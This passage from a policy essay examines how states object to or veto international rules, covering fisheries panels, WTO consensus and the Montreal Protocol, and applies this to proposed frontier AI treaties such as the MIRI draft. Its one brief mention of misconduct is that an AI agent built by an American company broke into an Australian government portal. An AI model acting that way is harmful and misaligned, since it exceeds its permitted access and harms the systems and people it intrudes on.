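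The first case, in 2013, involved a Russian ship called the *Lafayette*. Russia reported that it had caught 41,315 tonnes of jack mackerel in 2010. French inspectors in Tahiti had found no fishing gear on board and believed the ship was a former oil tanker converted to process fish. Peruvian records showed that four Peruvian boats had transferred 31,275 tonnes to it. The Commission based the 2013 quotas on 2010 catches and disregarded the *Lafayette*'s figures, so Russia got no quota. Russia objected and gave itself 19,944 tonnes.

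The panel found that giving Russia no share of the catch was discriminatory, because Russia had a long history in the fishery and nobody had convincingly justified excluding it, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013). But the panel rejected Russia's substitute measure because the extra 19,944 tonnes could have come at the expense of other fleets. It recommended that Russian ships start fishing only when the other fleets seemed likely to leave part of the 360,000-tonne total limit uncaught, and that they stop when the total catch reached that limit.

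Ecuador lost on every point in 2018. It wanted to develop a fishery on the high seas and asked for 6,500 tonnes, but the Commission kept its quota at 1,179 tonnes. Ecuador had missed the 2017 meeting that set the shares for several years, which it attributed to the effects of a 2016 earthquake. It argued that the Commission had relied only on past catches, which favoured countries that already had fleets, and had neglected the needs of developing countries.

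The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018) took those needs seriously but gave the Commission a "wide margin of discretion" over quotas, and required an objector to present compelling evidence that the Commission had exceeded it. Ecuador had received a quota in 2015 without any past catch on the high seas, so past catches could not have been the only criterion. Many other members with quotas were also developing countries. The panel added that continuing to refuse Ecuador an increase might eventually become discrimination. It also rejected Ecuador's proposed alternative, which would have drawn on fish set aside for the coastal waters of Peru and Ecuador and so risked raising the total catch.

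The third case came in 2023, after the Commission voted by 13 to 3 for new shares that would in principle last ten years. Chile's share grew, three countries received quotas for the first time, and the other members' shares fell by about 8 per cent each. China, Peru and Russia voted against. China and Russia objected, but China withdrew its objection before the panel heard the case.

The panel objected to how the Commission had made the decision, because members had negotiated for only five days over shares meant to last a decade and had paid too little attention to the concerns of Russia and countries in a similar position. It did not find that the size of Russia's quota was discriminatory. Only six members had been catching significant amounts of the fish, and three of them had voted against the measure. The panel let Russia take up to 33,974 tonnes, less than the 35,452 it had claimed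 but somewhat more than the Commission had allowed.

World Fishing reported that in February 2024 the members agreed by consensus on new shares for the next decade. Under SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure for Trachurus murphyi* (2026), adopted in March 2026, Russia has 3.24 per cent, close to the 3.28 per cent it held before the disputed vote. Ecuador has 1.16 per cent, slightly more than it asked for in 2018 and nearly five times its share at the time. However, Ecuador's share now also covers fishing in its own waters, where it has agreed to apply the organisation's limits. The measure cites the 2018 and 2023 panels and no later one.

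How much the panels contributed to these gains is unclear. The stock has recovered well, and the total catch limit has risen from 438,000 tonnes in 2013 to more than 1.5 million in 2026, so members could give Ecuador more fish without taking any from their own fleets. A limit that fell every few years would leave much less room for such increases. Still, each panel reported within about six weeks of being set up, and the 2018 panel ruled against Ecuador but suggested several ways for the other members to help it. A small country with a good case can use this kind of procedure if it can afford its share of the costs.

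### Consensus at the World Trade Organization

Unlike an opt-out, a veto lets a state decide what other states may do. The World Trade Organization (WTO) normally decides by consensus, meaning that no member present at the meeting formally objects. Its rules allow voting on many matters, but members almost never vote. Some small members have no permanent office in Geneva, and a member that misses the meeting cannot object.

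India has used this power against the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which would require governments to publish their rules on foreign investment and simplify their permits. More than 120 of the WTO's 166 members support it, most of them developing countries. They want to add it to the WTO's rules as a *plurilateral* agreement, one that binds only the members that accept it. Under WTO rules, members can add such an agreement "exclusively by consensus", so the supporters can't resort to a vote.

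The agreement would not impose any duty on India, but the Indian government objects to how it came about. It argues that WTO members dropped investment from their negotiations in 2004 and that a group of members may not bring it back without every member's consent. It also argues that if this group succeeded, other groups could bring in whatever subjects they liked, and countries that stayed out would later face pressure to join. The supporters reply that one country should not prevent more than 120 others from accepting obligations that apply only to themselves.

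India and South Africa objected to adding the agreement to the WTO's rules at the 2024 ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi. India still refused at the next conference, in Yaoundé in March 2026, and the ministers left without adding it. The supporters could sign it as a separate treaty, but then they could not use the WTO's committees and dispute procedures.

India has also used a veto to win a concession. In July 2014 it held up a WTO agreement on faster customs procedures, which ministers had already approved, because it wanted better protection for its programme of buying and storing food for the poor. Four months later, WTO members promised not to bring legal challenges against such programmes until they found a permanent solution, and India let the customs agreement go ahead. India could hold out because it has a huge market and a government able to withstand criticism from nearly every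 trading partner. A country like Lesotho has the same formal veto but would find it much harder to use alone.

### Consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Decisions require consensus, so any party can block one. Most countries want binding rules, but the main military powers have preferred to apply existing law or agree on non-binding principles.

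Consensus is also hard for a small delegation. *Strained missions* (Bhila 2024) draws on interviews with diplomats and observation of the talks. A small state can vote on a General Assembly text without having helped to write it, but in Geneva its diplomats must understand the technical details well enough to negotiate them, often with little support from home. The talks also leave many countries out. Bhila counts 63 states in the Global South that have not joined the convention, and only one Western state, Andorra. Small states have nonetheless influenced the discussion, for example by raising the risk that biased algorithms will misidentify people as targets.

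Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons have also turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on these weapons in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. The resolution brought in countries outside the convention, but it could not force a military power to accept a treaty.

In Geneva in 2023, the parties to the convention asked a group of government experts to work out elements of an instrument by consensus and report to a review conference in 2026. They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules but again left open whether they would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat.

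A state that finds the rules too weak gains little from a veto, but it can leave the consensus body and write a treaty with other willing states. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this after talks under the same weapons convention disappointed them in 1996. They concluded the Ottawa treaty a year later, and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

### The Montreal Protocol's double majority

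The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten some limits without everyone's agreement. Article 2(9) lets them adjust the schedules for phasing out chemicals that the protocol already controls. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment with a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, as long as that majority includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notification, and it binds every party, including those that voted against it.

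The original 1987 rule favoured rich countries more, because the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, and rich countries used most of them. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to replace this requirement with the double majority, at a time when they were also trying to persuade China and India to join.

The double-majority rule may now protect rich countries more than poor ones. The protocol has 198 parties, of which about 148 count as developing countries. If all parties voted, an adjustment would need 132 votes to reach two-thirds. Even if all 50 or so richer parties supported it, at least 82 developing countries would have to as well, which is already more than half of them. Requiring a separate majority of developing countries would therefore add no protection. But developing countries could supply all 132 votes themselves,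 and only the requirement for a separate majority of richer parties could stop them. The developing countries' majority could still matter if many of them missed the vote.

In practice, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have agreed on adjustments by consensus. In 2007, for example, they made the main phase-out date for HCFCs, chemicals used in refrigeration, ten years earlier. The possibility of a vote probably helps, because a government that expects to lose one has a reason to settle for a concession. The protocol's fund for developing countries also makes a faster schedule easier to accept.

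Article 2(9) limits what a majority can impose. Controlling a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. In 2016, the parties amended the protocol to cover HFCs, which do little harm to the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. A party cannot opt out of an adjustment, but after an initial four years it may leave the protocol with a year's notice.

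### The procedures compared

| Agreement | Who may object | Grounds | By when | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties that allow reservations | A state that is joining | No reason needed, but the reservation must fit the treaty's purpose | On ratifying or acceding | Changes the treaty for that state; others may object |
| International Health Regulations | Any party | None needed to reject an amendment | 10 months for most states in 2024–25 | The amendment does not bind the objector |
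| Whaling convention | Any member | None needed | 90 days, longer once one member objects | The change does not bind the objector |
| South Pacific fisheries | Any Commission member | Discrimination, or conflict with the convention or the law of the sea | 60 days | The objector applies an equivalent measure, which a panel reviews |
| WTO, adding a plurilateral agreement | Any member present | None needed | At the meeting | The agreement stays outside the WTO for everyone |
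| Autonomous weapons talks | Any party to the weapons convention | None needed | At the meeting | No decision |
| Montreal Protocol, Article 2(9) | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group | None needed | At the vote | The adjustment fails for everyone; if it passes, it binds everyone |

When Norway objected to the whaling ban, countries that wanted to protect whales had no procedure for overruling the objection. The Montreal Protocol is better for states that want stronger rules, because they can bind reluctant parties with enough votes. The South Pacific procedure is a compromise in which an objector can escape a particular quota but still has to respect its purpose.

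### How strong states steer consensus

Strong states often get their way even when every member has a veto. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) explains how this happened in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The United States and the European Community usually shaped the agenda by working out proposals between themselves, testing them in small meetings and bringing a nearly finished package to the full membership. By then, a weak country could object only by rejecting the whole package, including the parts it wanted.

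If weaker countries still refused, stronger countries could threaten to leave. During the early-1990s talks that created the WTO, many developing countries did not want new rules on patents and services. The United States and the European Community combined these rules with market access in a single package, joined the new organisation and withdrew from the old GATT. A country that rejected the package would have lost its legal guarantee of access to the two largest markets in the world. Developing countries kept their formal veto throughout, but using it would have left them worse off than accepting the patent rules.

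Steinberg also explains why powerful states keep the consensus rule. When every member can object, negotiators learn which proposals weaker countries could accept, and those countries find it easier to defend the result at home. Strong states can then get most of what they want without forcing each country separately.

Steinberg wrote before India's recent vetoes, which kept one new agreement out of the WTO and show that a large developing country can stop a proposal with wide support. But the United States has used the same rule to greater effect. Since 2017 it has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which all members had agreed to create, and the body no longer functions as a result. A group of 130 members has repeatedly asked for the seats to be filled.

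A powerful state may also get a special exemption after a deal is agreed. In 2021 more than 130 countries and jurisdictions agreed on a global minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a company paid less than that in some country, its home government could collect the difference. If the home government did not, other countries where the company operated could. This backup rule was meant to stop one government from undermining the deal by staying out.

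The Trump administration declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a "revenge tax" on investors from countries that applied the second rule to American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups from both rules, and Congress dropped the proposed tax. On 5 January 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the talks, announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had accepted the arrangement. In principle, any country with a suitable tax system can apply for the exemption, but only the United States qualified initially.

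These countries also decide by consensus, so any of them could have objected. A small country that objected would have risked American retaliation and perhaps the collapse of the deal. By accepting the exemption, governments kept the right to tax American companies' local profits up to the 15 per cent minimum. Ireland, for example, can still collect any shortfall on profits that an American company reports in Ireland, but it has given up the right to collect a share of what the company avoids paying in a tax haven.

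## Whether outsiders' consent should matter when one state could endanger all

Small states often hold a veto that would hurt them too much to use. Whether they should hold one is a separate question, and it is harder to answer for AI than for taxes or fisheries. A country that overfishes leaves less for the others. If MIRI's draft agreement is right about superintelligence, a country that builds it could kill everyone, including people whose own governments had agreed to stop.

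### The case for a say

The argument for a right to object runs as follows:

1. People have a claim to a say in any rule that binds them or that governs a danger to them.
2. Frontier AI rules and risks reach every country.
3. A few states therefore may not settle those rules alone.

One basis for the claim to a say is *sovereign equality*, the UN Charter principle that all members have the same legal standing, whatever their size. Equals cannot legislate for one another, so each state must accept a rule before it is bound. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, gives this a democratic justification. Within a country, citizens who reasonably disagree can vote, and the losers obey because their votes counted equally. States disagree at least as deeply but have no common legislature. In Besson's view, international law gives the peoples of democratic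 states an equal voice by requiring those states' consent. A democratic state that refuses a rule is exempt from it, but the rule keeps its authority over others because neither its validity nor its authority comes from consent.

This works best when a refusal mainly affects the country that refuses. If Country N's parliament rejects a treaty on school textbooks, N's citizens live with the result, but if it rejects a limit on dangerous training, N's voters are also deciding about the safety of neighbours who have no vote there. Besson's exception covers only consent that respects basic political equality, and one could argue that a refusal that endangers other peoples fails that test.

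Another basis is the *all-affected principle*, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It comes from a rule in Justinian's code, written for children with several guardians, that what touches all must have the approval of all. Edward I of England quoted this rule when he summoned the clergy to parliament in 1295.

Taken literally, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it covers too much. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing marriage to one woman. Her choice affects all four, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. A government might say the same about what its companies train at home, but the comparison fails if the training could kill foreigners, because the woman's right to choose a husband does not include a right to put strangers' lives at risk. In 2007 the political theorist Robert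 Goodin pointed out that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect before knowing what the options are and which one will win, so the principle seems to give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. That is a reason to look for a narrower test for most decisions, but a worldwide vote is much less absurd for superintelligence, since the feared harm would reach everyone.

The likelihood of harm still matters. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The laboratory asked four physicists to review the danger, they found it negligible, and the collider started the next year. The United States did not seek other countries' consent. Foreigners had little to complain about if the physicists were right, but almost everyone would say the world should have had a vote if the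 risk had been one in a hundred. Outsiders' claim to a say in AI therefore depends partly on the risk estimates that governments are arguing about.

Some theorists prefer a narrower test that gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces. An ordinary party to the MIRI draft would pass, since the Executive Council's decisions bind it. N would pass too, even though the treaty does not bind it, because the parties could cut off its chip supply and, in the extreme case, attack its cluster.

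The second premise, that AI rules and risks reach every country, needs less defence. An agent built by an American company has already broken into an Australian government portal, and American chip rules apply to data centres on every continent. But a right to refuse does little about such effects. *Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) gives the example of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Its members have all agreed to its practices, but the countries that buy the oil have not, and requiring consent does nothing for the buyers. N is in the buyers' position when other states agree not to sell it chips, so it needs a seat where they make that decision.

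In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. António Guterres was responding to this exclusion when he said at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table," which is a much smaller request than a veto.

### Whether controls freeze the gap in capability

Many governments fear that the countries leading in AI will write rules that stop others from catching up. India has consistently raised this concern, and it objected to the NPT for a similar reason. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance also meant ensuring access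 for all, especially in the Global South.

The MIRI draft shows why they worry. It would halt larger training runs but preserve access to current AI applications that are safe. Suppose an American company trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP before the ban, and inspectors judged it safe. People could keep using that model, while N could not train one with 3 per cent as much computation. The company would keep its customers and experience, and N would have to rent access to the company's model.

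The drafters have a good answer on one point. A ceiling would burden the leading states most, because their companies would have to abandon the projects on which they have spent the most. Without a ceiling, the gap might not close, because the companies with the most chips and engineers would keep training, probably faster than N could follow. A freeze might therefore leave N closer to the frontier than a race would.

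But that answer does not address dependence. A country that rents its models can lose them overnight, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026. The freeze objection is therefore a strong reason to demand guaranteed access, help with local languages and a date for reviewing the limits, but a weak reason to let every country train whatever it likes, since N could have a good language model without the right to build superintelligence.

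If a danger affects 193 states, all 193 have a claim to a say in how to prevent it, but that does not give each of them a right of veto. Letting one state block the rule would give its view more weight than the views of the other 192 combined. The medieval maxim required everyone's approval, but a modern defender of the all-affected principle can accept a fair hearing and a vote.

### The case for overriding a refusal

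The opposing argument also has three steps:

1. The world can avoid some harms only if every state able to cause them holds back.
2. A right to refuse lets one such state defeat the protection of all.
3. For those harms, consent must therefore yield.

Guzman makes the general case against relying so heavily on consent. A change can benefit the world as a whole (a *Kaldor-Hicks improvement*) while leaving some states worse off. Under a rule of consent, only changes that benefit at least one state and harm none (*Pareto improvements*) can pass. Suppose pollution controls would cost one country 10 and benefit its neighbour by 20. The polluter will refuse, even though the two countries together would gain 10. If the neighbour pays the polluter 15, each ends up 5 better off. Such bargains become much harder to arrange among many states. The trading system began with 23 members, which form 253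 pairs, and now has 166, which form 13,695. Any member may also hold out for a larger payment once it realises how much the others need its agreement.

For AI, compensation works best with the states whose refusal is least dangerous. N wants a model that works in its own languages, and supervised computing or an adapted open model might satisfy it at modest cost. But a government that believes "whoever wins SI wins" expects to gain more from refusing than any payment could offer.

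Guzman also examines three purposes of requiring consent. Consent may make states more likely to comply, but states also break rules they have accepted, and a rule that some states break, such as the ban on war crimes, can still do good. Unanimity may make a rule seem legitimate, yet few people would want a national parliament in which any one member could stop a law. Requiring consent protects each state from harmful rules, but it also blocks many useful ones.

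The argument for overriding refusals is weakest in its first premise, which few harms fit. The NPT never included India, Pakistan or Israel, and North Korea left it, but Guzman still considers the treaty very successful because it may have greatly reduced the number of nuclear-armed states. Several holdouts also joined later, including South Africa in 1991, after dismantling its weapons, and Argentina, Brazil and Chile between 1995 and 1998. Forcing every holdout to join at the start might have made the world somewhat safer, but the treaty did not fail without them. Most AI harms are similar. If nine of ten countries make their developers guard against cyberattacks, there will probably be fewer attacks, even if the tenth does nothing. Universal restraint is essential only for a harm that a single project could inflict on everyone, such as the one the MIRI drafters fear.

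Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, uses game theory to work out when binding states without their consent is likely to succeed. The problem is that a rule imposed on everyone reaches more states but gives the unwilling ones a reason to break it. Helfer compares several situations:

- In a *stag hunt*, every hunter eats best if all hunt the stag together, but one who suspects that another will go after a hare does better to do the same. Once everyone is confident of the others, nobody wants to cheat.
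- In a *weakest-link* problem, the least careful participant sets the level of safety for all. Hijackers look for the airport with the worst security, so extra guards elsewhere add little.
- In a *prisoners' dilemma*, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither cheated.

Imposing a rule works well in a stag hunt, because it assures each state that the others will cooperate. Helfer's example is the Security Council's 2001 resolution on terrorist financing. The number of states that had ratified the underlying treaty rose from four to 156 by April 2007. Where everyone's security depended on the state with the weakest controls, governments often failed to comply because they lacked the means, and the Council's counter-terrorism committee began to arrange technical help. Imposing a rule is less likely to work in a prisoners' dilemma, because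 a new legal duty does not remove the reward for cheating.

Governments' beliefs determine which of these describes superintelligence. If they all think it would kill everyone, including its builder, none has a reason to build it, and they mainly need assurance that the others agree. If some think they could control it and dominate the rest, governments face a prisoners' dilemma. Overriding a government's refusal then achieves little unless someone can also detect and stop a secret project. Helfer's analysis is also limited to states that already belong to a treaty or an organisation, so for N it covers the Security Council but not the AI agreement's own council.

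### How many states have to hold back

The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of states that could cause it. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members could build a catastrophic system, and each has a 99 per cent chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 per cent. If only ten states could build it, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

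| States able to build the system | Chance that all hold back, if each does so with 95% probability | With 99% | With 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| 193 | 0.005% | 14% | 82% |

The calculation assumes that states decide independently, but they watch one another, share intelligence and react to the same events. If all 193 always made the same choice, the chance that all held back would be 99 per cent instead of 14. If they tended to break the limit at different times, it could fall to zero. With ten states, the range is only 90 to 99 per cent. The independent figure for ten is therefore close to the worst case, whereas the figure for 193 is of little use unless we know how the states' choices are linked. Linked choices also have a drawback, because one government's decision to start building might persuade several rivals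 to follow.

The assumption that every state is equally likely to hold back is also unrealistic. A country without a large computing cluster will almost certainly hold back, whatever it thinks of the treaty, while a government that hosts a leading developer faces a real temptation not to. The probability must also refer to some period. If each state has a 99 per cent chance of holding back in any one year, and outcomes are independent across states and years, the chance that ten states all hold back for ten years is only 37 per cent.

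The number of capable states will also change. At the pace of algorithmic progress that the MIRI drafters cite, in three years a training run that now needs 108,000 chips would need only 4,000, the size of N's cluster. That gives the drafters a reason to worry about N before it is dangerous, but a legal right that does no harm today could end when the facts change.

The risk added by an opt-out can be calculated in the same way. Suppose there are ten capable states, each with a 99 per cent chance of holding back. If an opt-out lowers one state's chance to 90 per cent, the chance that all ten hold back falls from 90 to 82 per cent. If a country that cannot build the system gets the same opt-out, the chance does not change. The added risk therefore depends on whether the country that opts out could build the system. A country that lets a foreign developer move its chips there counts as capable,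 even if none of the country's own engineers could build anything dangerous.

### What consent is worth in practice

Governments often consent to treaties under pressure, which is a problem for defenders of consent. Guzman compares the extreme case to a robber demanding money or life, and concedes that there is no simple way to distinguish a hard bargain from coercion. If N signs because its banks and chip suppliers leave it no alternative, its signature is poor evidence that the treaty serves its people. Besson requires consent to be free, fair and informed, a standard that would be hard for many existing treaties to meet.

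Weaker states can sometimes put pressure on stronger ones. Guzman recounts how Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 12 nautical miles from its coast, then 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. Britain sent its fishing fleet anyway and won a judgment at the International Court of Justice in 1974, but Iceland carried on and Britain eventually gave way. By 1982, 55 states claimed economic zones of 200 miles, and the Law of the Sea Convention adopted that limit the same year. Iceland could do this because the fish were near its coast. The Netherlands might have similar power over AI because it is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, but N does not.

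Another difficulty is that the right to consent belongs to governments, and some do not speak for their people. Guzman calls this a serious problem, though he thinks international law has little choice but to accept whatever government a country has. On Besson's account, the exception covers only refusals by democratic states, so a dictator who rejected a safety limit could not claim to be defending his people's equal voice. However, ignoring the dictator would not give those people a voice, and they would still bear the risks and the sanctions. Someone would also have to decide which countries were democratic, and the great powers would probably be lenient with their allies.

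Giving every state one vote gives people unequal weight, even if all the states are democracies. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India has more than 1.4 billion, so each Tuvaluan would have over 100,000 times the weight of an Indian. This inequality is a reason not to let a majority of states decide everything, and a stronger reason not to let any single state block a decision.

### Who decides if consent yields

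The argument against consent shows at most that N's refusal should not be decisive, not that the United States and China should decide instead. Those two countries host the developers whose projects most need restraint, and under the MIRI draft they would approve other countries' training runs and review any attack on a non-party. People generally do not accept a judge who has a stake in the case. The problem is worse when the facts are uncertain, because N's government may sincerely and reasonably believe that its language model is harmless.

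In practice, the states that escape rules made without consent are often the strongest. Guzman cites a count of 477 Security Council resolutions adopted under the UN Charter's enforcement chapter. With few exceptions, they targeted small, weak or unpopular states, since each permanent member can veto a measure against itself. If AI rules followed the same pattern, they would bind the states least able to build superintelligence but not the two most able to.

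Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, has some sympathy with the case against consent but calls it one-sided, because it leaves out which decisions belong at the global level at all. Krisch gives the example of competition law, where an American court in 1945 applied US law to agreements that foreign companies had made abroad, because of their effects in the United States. Europe and others later adopted similar approaches, and attempts to negotiate worldwide rules failed. Consent lost some of its importance, but the power went to countries with large markets rather than to a world assembly. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, call the article mainly descriptive but note its concern that informal institutions point towards more hierarchy. American controls on chips made abroad fit this pattern well.

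*Against Consent* proposes a milder remedy than its title suggests. Guzman wants international organisations to issue more recommendations and guidelines without waiting for every member to agree, and governments to face more pressure to follow them. This could help with incident reporting or testing standards, but it would do little to stop a government determined to build superintelligence, which is the case where the argument against consent is strongest.

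States that fear AI more than the rules governing it should be careful about defending the general principle that rules bind only states that consent to them. If 191 governments wanted a strict ceiling on AI training and the United States and China refused, that principle would exempt the two countries building the AI and leave the other 191 exposed to the danger. The argument that states should have a say in dangers they face would then count against a state's right to refuse rules.

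### A say without a veto

A middle position gives every affected state a say without letting any one of them block a rule against a danger to everyone. The European Union already works this way in many fields. Guzman describes how its members extended majority voting after ten new countries joined, because unanimity had become too hard to reach. A government that loses such a vote has had a chance to persuade the others and may win the next one, roughly like a citizen who voted against a law.

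The EU is not an easy model to copy, since its members trade heavily with one another, share courts and can leave. Another weakness of the position is that powerful states may offer outsiders a say that changes nothing. Under the MIRI draft, a delegate invited to the Executive Council's discussions could speak there for years without ever affecting a threshold. The say would matter only if the builders needed at least some other states' votes, gave reasons when they overrode an objection, and let someone else review those reasons.

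It would also have to apply to the builders. If one reckless project could kill everyone, the United States and China have the weakest claim to refuse a limit on building superintelligence, because they are the most able to build it. A country with no large cluster could keep a broad right to refuse with almost no risk to anyone. N falls in between. Its language model poses little danger by today's standards, but its chips may become more useful as algorithms improve. N would have good reason to object if its two most powerful market rivals alone decided when that had happened.

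## How objection rights could be written into a frontier AI agreement

An agreement that lets states object to rules but not veto them must specify who hears an objection, how quickly, and what the objecting state may do in the meantime. Published proposals for AI agreements contain few such provisions. They cover how a state can withdraw in more detail than how it can object and remain a party.

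### Amending and leaving the MIRI draft

Article XIV of the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council amend the whole agreement by consensus, so at first the United States and China could amend it alone. The Council must send every party the proposed amendment, with its reasons and expected effects, but the other parties do not vote. A party may suggest an amendment, which the Council must consider but may reject. All parties meet every three years to review the agreement, but the draft gives this conference no power to amend it. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but Article XIV does not require any support beyond the Council's.

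Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Without that protection, an ordinary party could join on one set of terms and later have to obey another. It could avoid the new terms only by leaving the agreement, which Article XV makes burdensome.

A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Within that period, it must place all its chip-making equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100s under Council-approved control, or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it faces Protective Actions on the same terms as any other non-party. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond those they readily found in earlier treaties. One of their concerns is that a state could join, build up a chip industry under the agreement, and then leave.

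That danger is real, but the rule also covers chips that a state owned before it joined. Country N would bring in 4,000 chips and could not take them back if it left. A narrower rule, requiring a departing state to give up only what it acquired as a party, would give N less reason to stay outside.

### Finke's four-month notice period

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit training compute. Finke's concern is instead that a weaker state outside the agreement may catch up. Suppose this state obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four. The parties would want to leave and resume training before the outsider could overtake them, so Finke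 recommends four months' notice for withdrawal.

Four months' notice is short but not unusual. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which a little over a quarter had notice periods of four months or less. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, while the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve and keeps a party bound for longer if it is fighting a war when the notice runs out.

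MIRI's twelve-month notice period gives the remaining parties time to disarm a departing state, while Finke's four-month period lets a leading state get back into the race. Neither period was meant for a small party that simply disagrees with a new limit. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because countries have disputed withdrawals from earlier arms treaties. A party would then normally need the consent of all the others to leave.

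Finke's agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to agree on them. If they did not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

This gives a small party more power than it has under the MIRI draft, but the power mainly helps governments that want the limit gone, since they can refuse to agree and wait for the agreement to expire. Refusing doesn't help a government that finds the limit too weak, because it would lose even that limit. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead if unanimity looked unlikely, but small parties would probably not be in that group.

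### A compute cap and a certificate

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that is easier to join and to leave. It would be open to every state and take effect 60 days after any two ratify it, and parties could withdraw with six months' notice. All parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds above which developers face regulation (10²¹ FLOP) and a ban (10²⁴ FLOP). An agency that the parties have yet to negotiate would adjust both thresholds.

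No single state can stop this treaty from entering into force. Two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force, though it would then affect no developers. The draft has no voting rule for the yearly conference, and it leaves the parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. It doesn't punish states that don't join. But N would give up more by joining this treaty than by joining the MIRI agreement, because Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development. N would have to give up existing models the size of DeepSeek-V3 as well as its own plan.

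*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of AI companies. An International AI Organization would check whether each country had adequate rules and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. The organization could make these bans a condition of certification, so a government that spared an uncertified trading partner would risk losing its own certificate. But the system might unravel if one or two large markets left.

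Trager and colleagues, for example, suggest licences for models above 10²⁴ FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 chips. N could therefore train its language model if it became certified and its own regulator approved the project. If N couldn't afford a skilled enough regulator, the organisation could monitor N's companies on its behalf and leave N to impose any penalties. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also recommends such practical help, because future rules may deny powerful AI to countries with weak oversight.

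Trager and colleagues want both frontier and other states on the organisation's board, along with experts and civil society, but they don't specify how votes would be divided. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the organisation and use trade to draw in the rest. States that joined later would then face standards that others had written. The plan offers help to a country that fails to qualify but no appeal, which is a serious gap because the states judging a country may also be its competitors. According to the plan's own legal analysis, trade law forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism, and an appeal would be a good way to detect both.

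| Proposal | Who changes the limits | Leaving | N's planned model, if N joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The Executive Council, by consensus | 12 months' notice and loss of large clusters | Banned without an exception |
| Finke | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes | 4 months' notice | Depends on the agreed limit |
| Miotti | A future agency, with yearly reviews by all parties | 6 months' notice | Banned, along with existing models of that size |
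| Trager and colleagues | The new organisation | No fixed notice; loss of market access | Allowed with a licence |

### Five model clauses

None of these proposals lets a state object to a particular limit before an independent panel. The five clauses below would add that right and some others to the MIRI draft. They are invented, like Country N, although most draw on existing agreements. Their numbers are illustrative.

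> *Notice and comment.* Before the parties change a limit or act against a non-party, the technical body publishes the proposal and its reasons. Any state may comment within 30 days, and the body must reply in writing. In an emergency, the parties may act at once and hear comments afterwards. A non-party may ask an independent reviewer to examine any measure against it.

This clause would stop the parties from deciding facts about N without hearing from N. WTO members already notify one another of many draft product rules and must take comments into account. The thirty days match how long an emergency threshold change lasts under the MIRI draft, so comments would arrive before the Council decided whether to keep the change.

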